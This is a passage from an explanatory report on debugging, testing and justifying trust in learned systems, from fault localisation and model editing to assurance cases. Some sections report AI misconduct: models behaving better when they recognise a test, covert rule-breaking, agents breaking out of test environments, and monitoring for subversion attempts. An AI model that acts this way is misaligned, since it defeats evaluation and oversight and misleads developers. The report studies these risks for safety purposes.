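Many failures come from a poor choice in the program that trains the network, such as a learning rate that is too high or the wrong loss function. Several tools look for these faults automatically. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor the training run for known symptoms, such as abnormal values, and UMLAUT also checks the program's settings. Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without running it. DeepFD uses classifiers to recognise each fault from a record of the training run. Its developers trained the classifiers on records from working programs into which they had put known faults.

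*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools with GPT-4 on 22 faulty programs. The researchers had introduced the fault in 13 of the programs, and developers had made the faults in the other nine. Recall is the share of the true faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Precision, known fix only | Recall, alternative fixes accepted |
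|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The last column comes from a search for other changes that repaired a program about as well as the known fix, or better. DeepFD's recall nearly doubles in that column, so many of its apparent mistakes were useful suggestions. This makes it hard to claim that a tool has found "the" fault. For example, if a network learns too slowly, raising the learning rate and training for longer may both help, and the success of one change does not prove that the other setting was right.

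GPT-4's lead is large, but on the nine real faults its recall was only 0.62 before the researchers accepted alternatives. It usually listed five to ten possible causes, so a developer working through the list would try more wrong suggestions than right ones. One of the researchers also had to match its free-text answers to fault types by hand.

DeepFD's results call for similar caution. *DeepFD* (2022) reported correct diagnoses for 52 per cent of 52 buggy programs, against 27 per cent for the best earlier tool. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' comparison, notes that the real faults it used came from DeepFD's benchmark, which had influenced the fault types DeepFD was trained to detect.

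Automatic repair tools that don't use language models did less well. Kim and colleagues found that trying random settings often beat AutoTrainer, the most advanced repair tool from software engineering. None of these tools addresses labels, so none would have found the 120 mislabelled signs.

### Repairing the component

It is hard to list everything that a change to a learned model will affect, because the model mixes its inputs and a change to one alters how it uses the others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues called this entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". In ordinary code, a programmer who corrects a conversion factor can usually list the calculations that use it.

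Suppose a model combines two estimates of the lane centre, one from the lane marking with a typical error of 10 cm and one from the kerb with a typical error of 5 cm. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the estimates weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If engineers improve the marking detector so that its error also falls to 5 cm, retraining moves both weights to 0.5. The model now depends much less on the kerb, although the kerb detector has not changed. An improvement can even make the system less accurate. If a later component has learned to subtract a constant 10 cm error, removing that error at its source leaves the system's output off by 10 cm.

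*FIT Machine Learning Systems*, a talk about explaining such systems, argues that interactions of this kind are a harder long-term problem than any single model. It recommends adding new statistical tests after deployment, because other teams may later use a component for purposes its makers did not foresee.

Retraining on corrected data removes the cause of the misread sign, but it produces a new model that may behave differently from the old one on any input. Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on a smaller set of examples. It takes less computation than retraining, but it can make the model worse at tasks that the smaller set does not cover. Direct model editing calculates new values for selected weights.

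A well-known editing method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It treats a weight matrix W in the middle of a language model as a store that turns a key k, which represents a subject, into a value v, which represents facts about it. To make key k* produce a new value v*, it replaces W by

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For another key k, the output changes in proportion to k*ᵀC⁻¹k, so a side effect is largest where a different subject has a similar key.

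Meng and colleagues tested factual edits on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After inserting a false fact, they checked whether the model rated it more probable than the true one, whether this held when the question was reworded, and whether the model still gave the right answer for related subjects.

| Repair | Prefers the new fact (%) | Also with other wording (%) | Keeps related facts (%) |
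|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the new fact but damaged answers about related subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented most of this damage, but the model then often failed to use the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well at inserting the fact, preserving related answers and handling rewordings, but only for one edit at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in 2024 that models given many successive edits first forgot gradually, then abruptly lost most of their abilities.

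A successful edit is weak evidence about where the fault was. Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by disturbing a model and restoring individual activations. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the results of this method hardly predict which layer is best to edit.

Editing the sign reader or briefly fine-tuning it could stop the misreading quickly. But the next full retraining will bring the fault back unless someone also corrects the 120 wrong labels in the training set.

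### Confirming the repair

Engineers have to confirm that the repair fixed the failure and broke nothing else. Retesting the image that started the investigation is not enough, since the new model might read it correctly by luck. They also need to test new photographs of electronic signs, including signs that show 80, because the corrected labels may have made the model more likely to read those as 30.

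Suppose the old sign reader misread 200 of the 10,000 test images. The repaired one reads 63 of those correctly but misreads 50 that the old one got right, so it makes 187 mistakes. Churn alone produces some regressions, so the count of 50 is hard to interpret without knowing how many occur when the model is retrained with the uncorrected labels. If that retraining causes 46 on average, the repair itself may account for only four.

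The total also does not show which kinds of input the regressions affect. Fifty scattered mistakes on muddy signs may be acceptable, but ten on signs at roadworks may indicate a new bug.

### Finding the step at which an agent failed

Language-model agents can be hard to debug even though they leave a record that programmers can read. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a failure may become visible only many steps after the decision that caused it. When several agents work together, programmers also have to determine which one caused the failure.

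Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made finding the agent and step responsible for a failure a measurable task. They looked for the decisive error in each failed run, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

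The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases. A different method was best at finding the exact step, which it did in 14.2 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent for random guessing averaged the same way. The results were more useful in aggregate, because on the long runs of one hand-built system every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This may be enough to decide which agent to improve.

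Accuracy has since improved. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how information passed from step to step and then ask a language model which correction would have made the run succeed. They identified the exact faulty step in 50 per cent of the runs of automatically generated systems and 32.8 per cent of the longer runs of the hand-built one. On the longer runs, that is two more runs out of 58 than the previous best method. For those runs, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions were more than 30 steps from the labelled step when the methods used a small language model.

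Incomplete records make faults harder to find. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21 per cent of the cases, developers could not reliably determine the cause from such a record. On 220 failed runs with complete records, a language-model agent found the faulty step 30 per cent of the time, but 17 per cent when the researchers hid the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning parts of the system raised the average to 33 per cent.

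Which step counts as the cause of a failure also depends on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Correcting either step could have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the invention because it came first, while Chen and colleagues attribute it to the checker because the run was still recoverable until the check.

Some disagreement remains under any rule. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels of 14 uncertain, often because the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53 per cent of the clear cases but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. Clearer tasks give better labels. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect,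 was 0.91 for runs of about 29 steps but 0.67 for programming runs of about 120 steps.

One way to be certain of the labels is to cause the failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, contains 12,326 failures created by inserting an error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the insertion leaves traces. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning therefore finds the error in 99.7 per cent of runs, regardless of the reasoning's content, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 per cent. Language models fine-tuned on these labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

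Another benchmark mixes inserted and natural failures. A simple word-based classifier that reads one step at a time scored 66 per cent on the inserted failures, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4.1. On the natural failures, the classifier scored 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 55 per cent. A high score on inserted faults may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on natural ones.

### Testing a suspected cause by intervention

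DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, looks for faults without using the labels. It proposes a faulty step, changes the instruction or plan at that point, and runs the agents from there three times. It counts the suspected cause as validated if at least two of the runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make little progress and still fail.

Across three sets of tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspected causes. They validated 49 (21 per cent), partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the changed instruction. In one of these cases, DoVer told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll a little at a time. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files,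 DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. The fault was a missing ability, which did not appear in any single step of the record.

An agent may also succeed the second time by luck. Ma and colleagues first reran 57 tasks that had failed when Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, and five succeeded without any intervention. As a rough estimate from that rate, an agent would succeed in at least two of three independent runs only about 2 per cent of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the validated causes. However, a better instruction can rescue a run whose original instruction was adequate, so validation is stronger evidence that the change works than that the blamed step was at fault.

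### What a measure of debuggability would record

These experiments suggest a three-part measure. For a stated set of failures, engineers would record the time from the first alert to a confirmed cause, the share of suspected causes that an intervention confirmed, and the number of regressions per repair beyond those from retraining alone. For the misread sign, the record might be four working days, one confirmed cause out of three suspected, and four additional regressions in 10,000 images. Researchers have measured something close to each part, though on different systems.

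| Part of the measure | Closest measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cause | Shah and colleagues: 56.8 per cent less time to reproduce a bug; Zhang and colleagues: about 27 minutes of expert work per failed run | Neither timed the search through to a confirmed cause |
| Share of causes confirmed by intervention | Ma and colleagues: 49 of 234 | Reruns from the same step without the change |
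| Regressions per repair | Meng and colleagues: related facts kept after an edit | Repairs of real faults, and comparison with ordinary retraining |

None of these studies followed the same failures from the alert to a confirmed repair. To do so, researchers could plant faults such as the 120 wrong labels, give the failing model to engineers who do not know what is wrong, and record all three quantities. Given Xu and Gao's findings, they would also need to include natural failures. Estimating the share of confirmed causes to within 10 percentage points requires testing up to 96 independent suspected causes. If each test took two working days, one engineer would need most of a year.

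## How much evidence justifies trust

Debugging and monitoring reduce the number of failures, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining ones are rare enough to depend on the system. That requires a claim precise enough to be wrong. An example is that the camera model misplaces the lane by more than 35 cm in fewer than one in 10,000 images of dry motorways in daylight. Trust in this claim is justified to the extent that the evidence would be unlikely if the claim were false. (Whether drivers feel confident is a separate question.)

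### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a record is improbable, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate that engineers cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

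p ≈ 3/n

This rule gives the earlier figures of about 300 tests for a 99 per cent success rate and 3 in a million for the simulated drone flights.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a test would end without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the component is good enough also depends on what engineers knew before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

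If failures occur, a larger number replaces the 3. The right-hand column applies this to US driving, which has about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Failures observed | Number that replaces 3 | Miles needed to support a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

### Miles on the road and hours in the air

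*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, made the figure of 275 million miles well known. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the report's authors, Kalra and Paddock, considered a fleet of 100 test cars, which would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, and one twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance.

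Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list asked, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years.

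*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the published estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes that uses the upper confidence limit of the rate, as the table above does. This improves the calculation, but hundreds of millions of miles are still needed, whichever distribution is used.

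Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. RAND put the rate of reported injuries for human drivers at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million driverless miles without an injury would be evidence of a rate at least as low. This is why the useful studies of driverless cars so far concern injuries. Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 85 per cent rarer than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The company's employees did the study, and the result depends on how well they estimated the human rate, but the difference is large.

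For deaths alone, the evidence was still thin. By the end of September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, and its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes, apparently through the actions of other road users. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes. With them included, the mileage supports only a rate below about 5 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, it would have supported only a rate below 2.4, which is over twice the human rate. But the fleet was already driving about 2 million miles a week, so it could cover 275 million miles within a couple of years, and mileage is no longer the obstacle it was when Kalra and Paddock wrote.

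Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 100 years for 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for any software. It also rejected extrapolating from the faults that developers had found and fixed as a way around the problem.

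Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly found that one can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. But a modest level is sometimes enough. For example, an emergency shutdown system that must work on 999 out of 1,000 demands needs only about 3,000 realistic tests. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because those who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

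### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials represent future use and that the component stays the same. Both assumptions often fail for learned components.

Consider the operating conditions first. Let w be the largest factor by which any type of situation becomes more common after the test. The failure rate can then grow by at most the same factor, so a clean record of n trials supports only

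p ≲ 3w/n

If snow rises from 2 per cent of driving in the test to 20 per cent in use, w is 10. A record of 30,000 clean trials then supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If the test contained no snow, w is infinite and the record gives no guarantee. The extreme case is an attacker who can reproduce a failing image at will.

Updates cause a different problem, because the driving record from before retraining is for a different model. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks. Each version drives 16 million miles, enough to support a claim that its rate is below 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 17 times the human rate. The total mileage across versions can grow without improving this figure.

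Some evidence about an old classifier carries over to a new version, because the new error rate is at most the old error rate plus the churn, which is the fraction of inputs on which the two versions disagree. If the old rate is below one in 10,000 and both versions give the same answers on 30,000 stored images, the new rate is below about two in 10,000. But retraining a network usually changes far more than one answer in 10,000, which makes the bound useless. If the model steers a vehicle, a different estimate would also have led the vehicle to a different place, and the stored images don't show what the camera would have seen there.

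### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently in real use. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use even if nobody intends it to.

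In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro and people could tell evaluation transcripts from real ones. Gemini scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers manipulated its reasoning, it acted covertly less often if it believed it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore not appear in real use.

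The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests are informative, so the limit becomes

3 / ((1 − d) n)

If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests (d = 0.9), 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises every test, a clean record of any length is no evidence about failures in real use. Evaluators cannot measure d reliably, because a model may recognise a test without any sign of this in its output. They can, however, make tests from recorded real tasks and compare the results with the failure rate in monitored use. A large difference would suggest that the model behaves differently when tested, but a small one is reassuring only if the monitoring catches most failures.

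### Prior evidence and simulation

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have tested earlier versions, analysed the design or proved part of it correct. Bayesian inference combines such prior evidence with the test record, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify these probabilities in detail. The choice of prior strongly affects the result. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that, under a prior that treats all failure rates alike, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without one.

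Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2011, asks for less. Engineers state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some very low value ε. The method then considers all priors compatible with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. To test the claim that the rate is at most p, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n failure-free trials, confidence in the claim is at least

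θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the driving example, let p be the human death rate per mile and ε a tenth of it.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle is ten times as safe as a human | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the mileage by almost three quarters. With weak prior evidence, the method requires more than the 275 million miles given by the simple rule, because the Bayesian result is an actual probability that the vehicle is safe enough. A figure such as 90 per cent is then difficult to justify. An accurate statement about the previous version might not be enough if the camera model has since changed.

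Simulation helps by concentrating on the situations that matter. Suppose another car cuts in front of the vehicle once every 1,000 miles. To keep fatal crashes of this type below 1.09 per 100 million miles, fewer than about one in 92,000 cut-ins can end in a fatal crash. By the rule of three, 275,000 simulated cut-ins without a fatal crash are enough to show this, and a computer can run them in a short time. Encountering that many cut-ins on real roads would take 275 million miles of driving.

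The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that a simulated cut-in is as difficult for the camera model as a real one, which engineers can check by recreating real recordings in the simulator. The second is that the catalogue of dangerous situations is complete. The National Academies recommend building an exhaustive catalogue at the start of development, but engineers again need statistical evidence to judge whether it is exhaustive. If 10 million real miles contain nothing outside the catalogue, unlisted situations could still occur up to 30 times per 100 million miles. That is far above the permitted death rate, so the vehicle also needs a safe response to unlisted situations.

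### An assurance case for the camera model

No single test can justify the claim, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that breaks a claim about the system into narrower claims, each backed by evidence. When the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

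Several standards call for such arguments, including UL 4600 for autonomous products and ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The most detailed public guidance for a learned component is AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. The table shows its six stages applied to the lane-keeping vehicle.

| Stage | What developers have to establish | Lane-keeping example |
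|---|---|---|
| Scope | The safety requirement and the component's part in it | With 99.9% probability, the vehicle stays within 50 cm of the centre for an hour on dry motorways in daylight |
| Requirements | What the component must do to meet it | The camera error exceeds 35 cm in at most one in 72 million images |
| Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Images from up to 50 cm either side of the centre, with worn paint and low sun |
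| Learning | A suitable model and training process | Comparison of several networks on the developers' own test images |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on data its developers have not used | 30,000 images from separate stretches of road |
| Deployment | That the evidence still holds in the complete vehicle | A monitor, a backup system and tests on the road |

In the second row, 35 cm (50/1.4) is the largest camera error that keeps the vehicle within 50 cm of the centre. An hour contains 72,000 images, so keeping the probability of a violation below 0.001 over the hour requires a rate per image below 0.001/72,000, or one in 72 million.

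If all 30,000 verification images pass, they support an error rate below one in 10,000, but this upper limit is still 7,200 times too high. Reaching the required limit by testing the camera model alone would take 216 million independent images, all of which must pass. Another part of the system therefore has to provide the remaining reduction, for instance a monitor that detects large errors and switches to a backup before the vehicle leaves its lane. The monitor may then miss at most one error in 7,200. Engineers can test that with about 21,600 injected camera errors, all of which the monitor must catch. Each test result has 95 per cent confidence, so both limits hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

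The case now depends on whether the injected errors resemble the natural ones, which is doubtful because diagnostic tools performed so differently on the two. Writing out the argument doesn't remove this weakness, but it lets a reviewer see where it is and ask for better evidence there.

The National Academies add that the verification team should be separate from the developers and specify its own data. They also suggest that several teams draw up the requirements independently, since agreement between the teams suggests that the requirements are valid. Testers can check whether a model relies on accidental regularities by changing the background of an image and seeing whether the answer stays the same. In the lane-keeping case, they might remove the kerb.

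Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and is never final. For the camera model, retraining invalidates the verification row, and a new type of road paint may invalidate the data row as well.

### Calculating confidence while the system runs

Conditions on a road or runway can change within seconds, much faster than a written case does. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, therefore calculate confidence in a claim while the system is running. In their system, which is similar to the lane-keeping example, an unmanned aircraft taxis along a runway. A network of about 100 layers uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a conventional controller uses these estimates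 to steer. The claim is that the aircraft's true distance from the centreline stays below 2 m.

The researchers built a second model, a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities influence each other over time. It divides the width of the runway into nine intervals and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. Three kinds of information enter the calculation:

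- the network's latest estimates and the previous position, which together determine where the controller will steer
- the camera image, from which 280 decision trees make their own estimate of the position
- a detector of unusual images, which reduces the weight of the image when it raises an alarm

The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven intervals within 2 m, which was about 95 per cent in one illustrated scenario. The model can also predict the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft needs to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the claim no longer counts as satisfied, and the aircraft can slow down or stop.

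Asaadi and colleagues tested the measure in a flight simulator, under conditions not used in developing either model. They compared it with accepting the camera network's own estimate as correct.

| Camera network trained in | Test conditions | Violations caught by the network's estimate | Violations caught by the assurance measure | False alarms, estimate | False alarms, measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
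| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for the method. Under clouds, the camera network missed almost every violation, while the assurance measure caught nearly all of them but raised some unnecessary alarms. The last row is more worrying because the measure missed a fifth of the violations even in the kind of weather the network had trained on. The results give percentages without the number of violations, so readers cannot apply the rule of three to the rows with 100 per cent. If there were 100 violations, for example, the measure could still miss up to 3 per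 cent.

The 30 per cent threshold came from engineering judgement. If a missed violation causes a loss L and an unnecessary stop causes a loss C, stopping is better once the probability of a violation exceeds C/(C + L). A threshold of 0.3 is therefore right if L is about 2.3 times C. That ratio may be reasonable for a limit of 2 m, which leaves some runway to spare, but it would be far too low if a violation meant leaving the pavement.

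Asaadi and colleagues designed part of the model to return equal probabilities for all nine intervals when its inputs are unlike anything in its data. This puts the probability of being outside the limit at 2/9, or 22 per cent, which is below the 30 per cent threshold. If the whole calculation ended with equal probabilities, the aircraft would carry on even though the model's output gave no information about its position. A separate rule for high uncertainty would solve this.

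The assurance measure is also a learned component, fitted to about 37,000 simulated images, so it needs its own evidence. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the reliability of its software to later work. They also had trouble getting enough useful data.

### Whether assurance cases catch errors

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a conventional aircraft, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a recent safety case that was meant to identify exactly such hazards. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the plane was safe and looked for evidence to support that conclusion.

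Attaching numbers to the argument does not solve this problem. In a 2017 review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway found that methods for calculating confidence from the structure of an assurance argument can give implausible results, and that the methods' inventors had usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment. Asaadi and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because they model the system instead of the argument and compare the result with measured positions.

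Borg and colleagues applied all the AMLAS stages to a learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake in a simulator. They published the complete safety case with its code and data, which makes errors easier for others to find but does not measure how many a normal review would miss. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in such a case, for example verification images that had leaked into the training set, and counting how many the reviewers notice. Even if reviewers found all of 30 planted flaws, they might still miss up to 10 per cent of similar ones.

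### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general models should use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI moved towards the idea after its agents broke out of their test environments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

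The guidelines address several of the weaknesses described above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for this recognition above which training cannot continue. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing describes a review process in which a colleague who did not help write the argument looks for gaps in it, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The dissent directly remedies the mistake in the Nimrod safety case, provided that its writer has enough time and independence.

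If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run has to pause automatically. In the September incident described earlier, most of the delay came after the alert, so this rule might have shortened it considerably.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempts to count as incidents even if a safeguard stops them. This makes statistical sense, because if safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, a developer who counts only the successful ones has one hundredth as many events for estimating how often attempts occur.

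OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. Outside review found problems that OpenAI's own preparations had not fixed. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

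It has also let in more outsiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that four organisations signed agreements in November to examine claims that complement the safety cases. He considers this less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

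- training did not reward it
- strong tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flag no attempts in a million internal sessions. If the monitors catch 90 per cent of attempts, the rule of three puts the rate of attempts below about 3.3 per million sessions. If they catch only 1 per cent, the bound rises to 300 per million. Apollo will therefore need to measure how many planted attempts the monitors catch before a clean record of internal use can be strong evidence that attempts are rare.

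## How people rely on systems with learned components

An assurance case can justify trust in a vehicle, but few drivers will read one. How they use the vehicle depends on what they expect of it, how busy they are and whether they have an alternative. Lee and See therefore distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is the attitude of a person who expects the automation to help when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because there is no alternative. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not change with the operator's attitude or behaviour.

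"Trusted" has yet another meaning in computer security, where a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy. A language-model agent that holds the password to a customer database is trusted in this sense even if every employee doubts it. Security engineers therefore want as few trusted components as possible, whereas a product designer may want users to trust the product more.

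| Term | What it describes | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude | The driver expects the vehicle to stay in its lane |
| Reliance | A person's behaviour | The driver looks away from the road |
| Trustworthiness | A property of the system | Large camera errors are as rare as the maker claims |
| Trusted, in security | A part's position in the system | A wrong camera estimate can take the vehicle out of its lane |

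### Calibrated trust and trust in a contract

Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not intervene while it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's real capabilities, resolution as how much trust changes when those capabilities change, and specificity as whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole machine.

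In an earlier example, the camera model was accurate on 98 per cent of dry roads, 80 per cent of wet roads and 96.2 per cent of roads overall. A driver who expects about 96 per cent accuracy in all weather is well calibrated on average. But their trust has no resolution, because it doesn't vary with the weather, and it is much too high in the rain.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that trust always concerns a contract, meaning a particular commitment about how the model will behave. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept the risk that it will not. Trust requires risk, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust.

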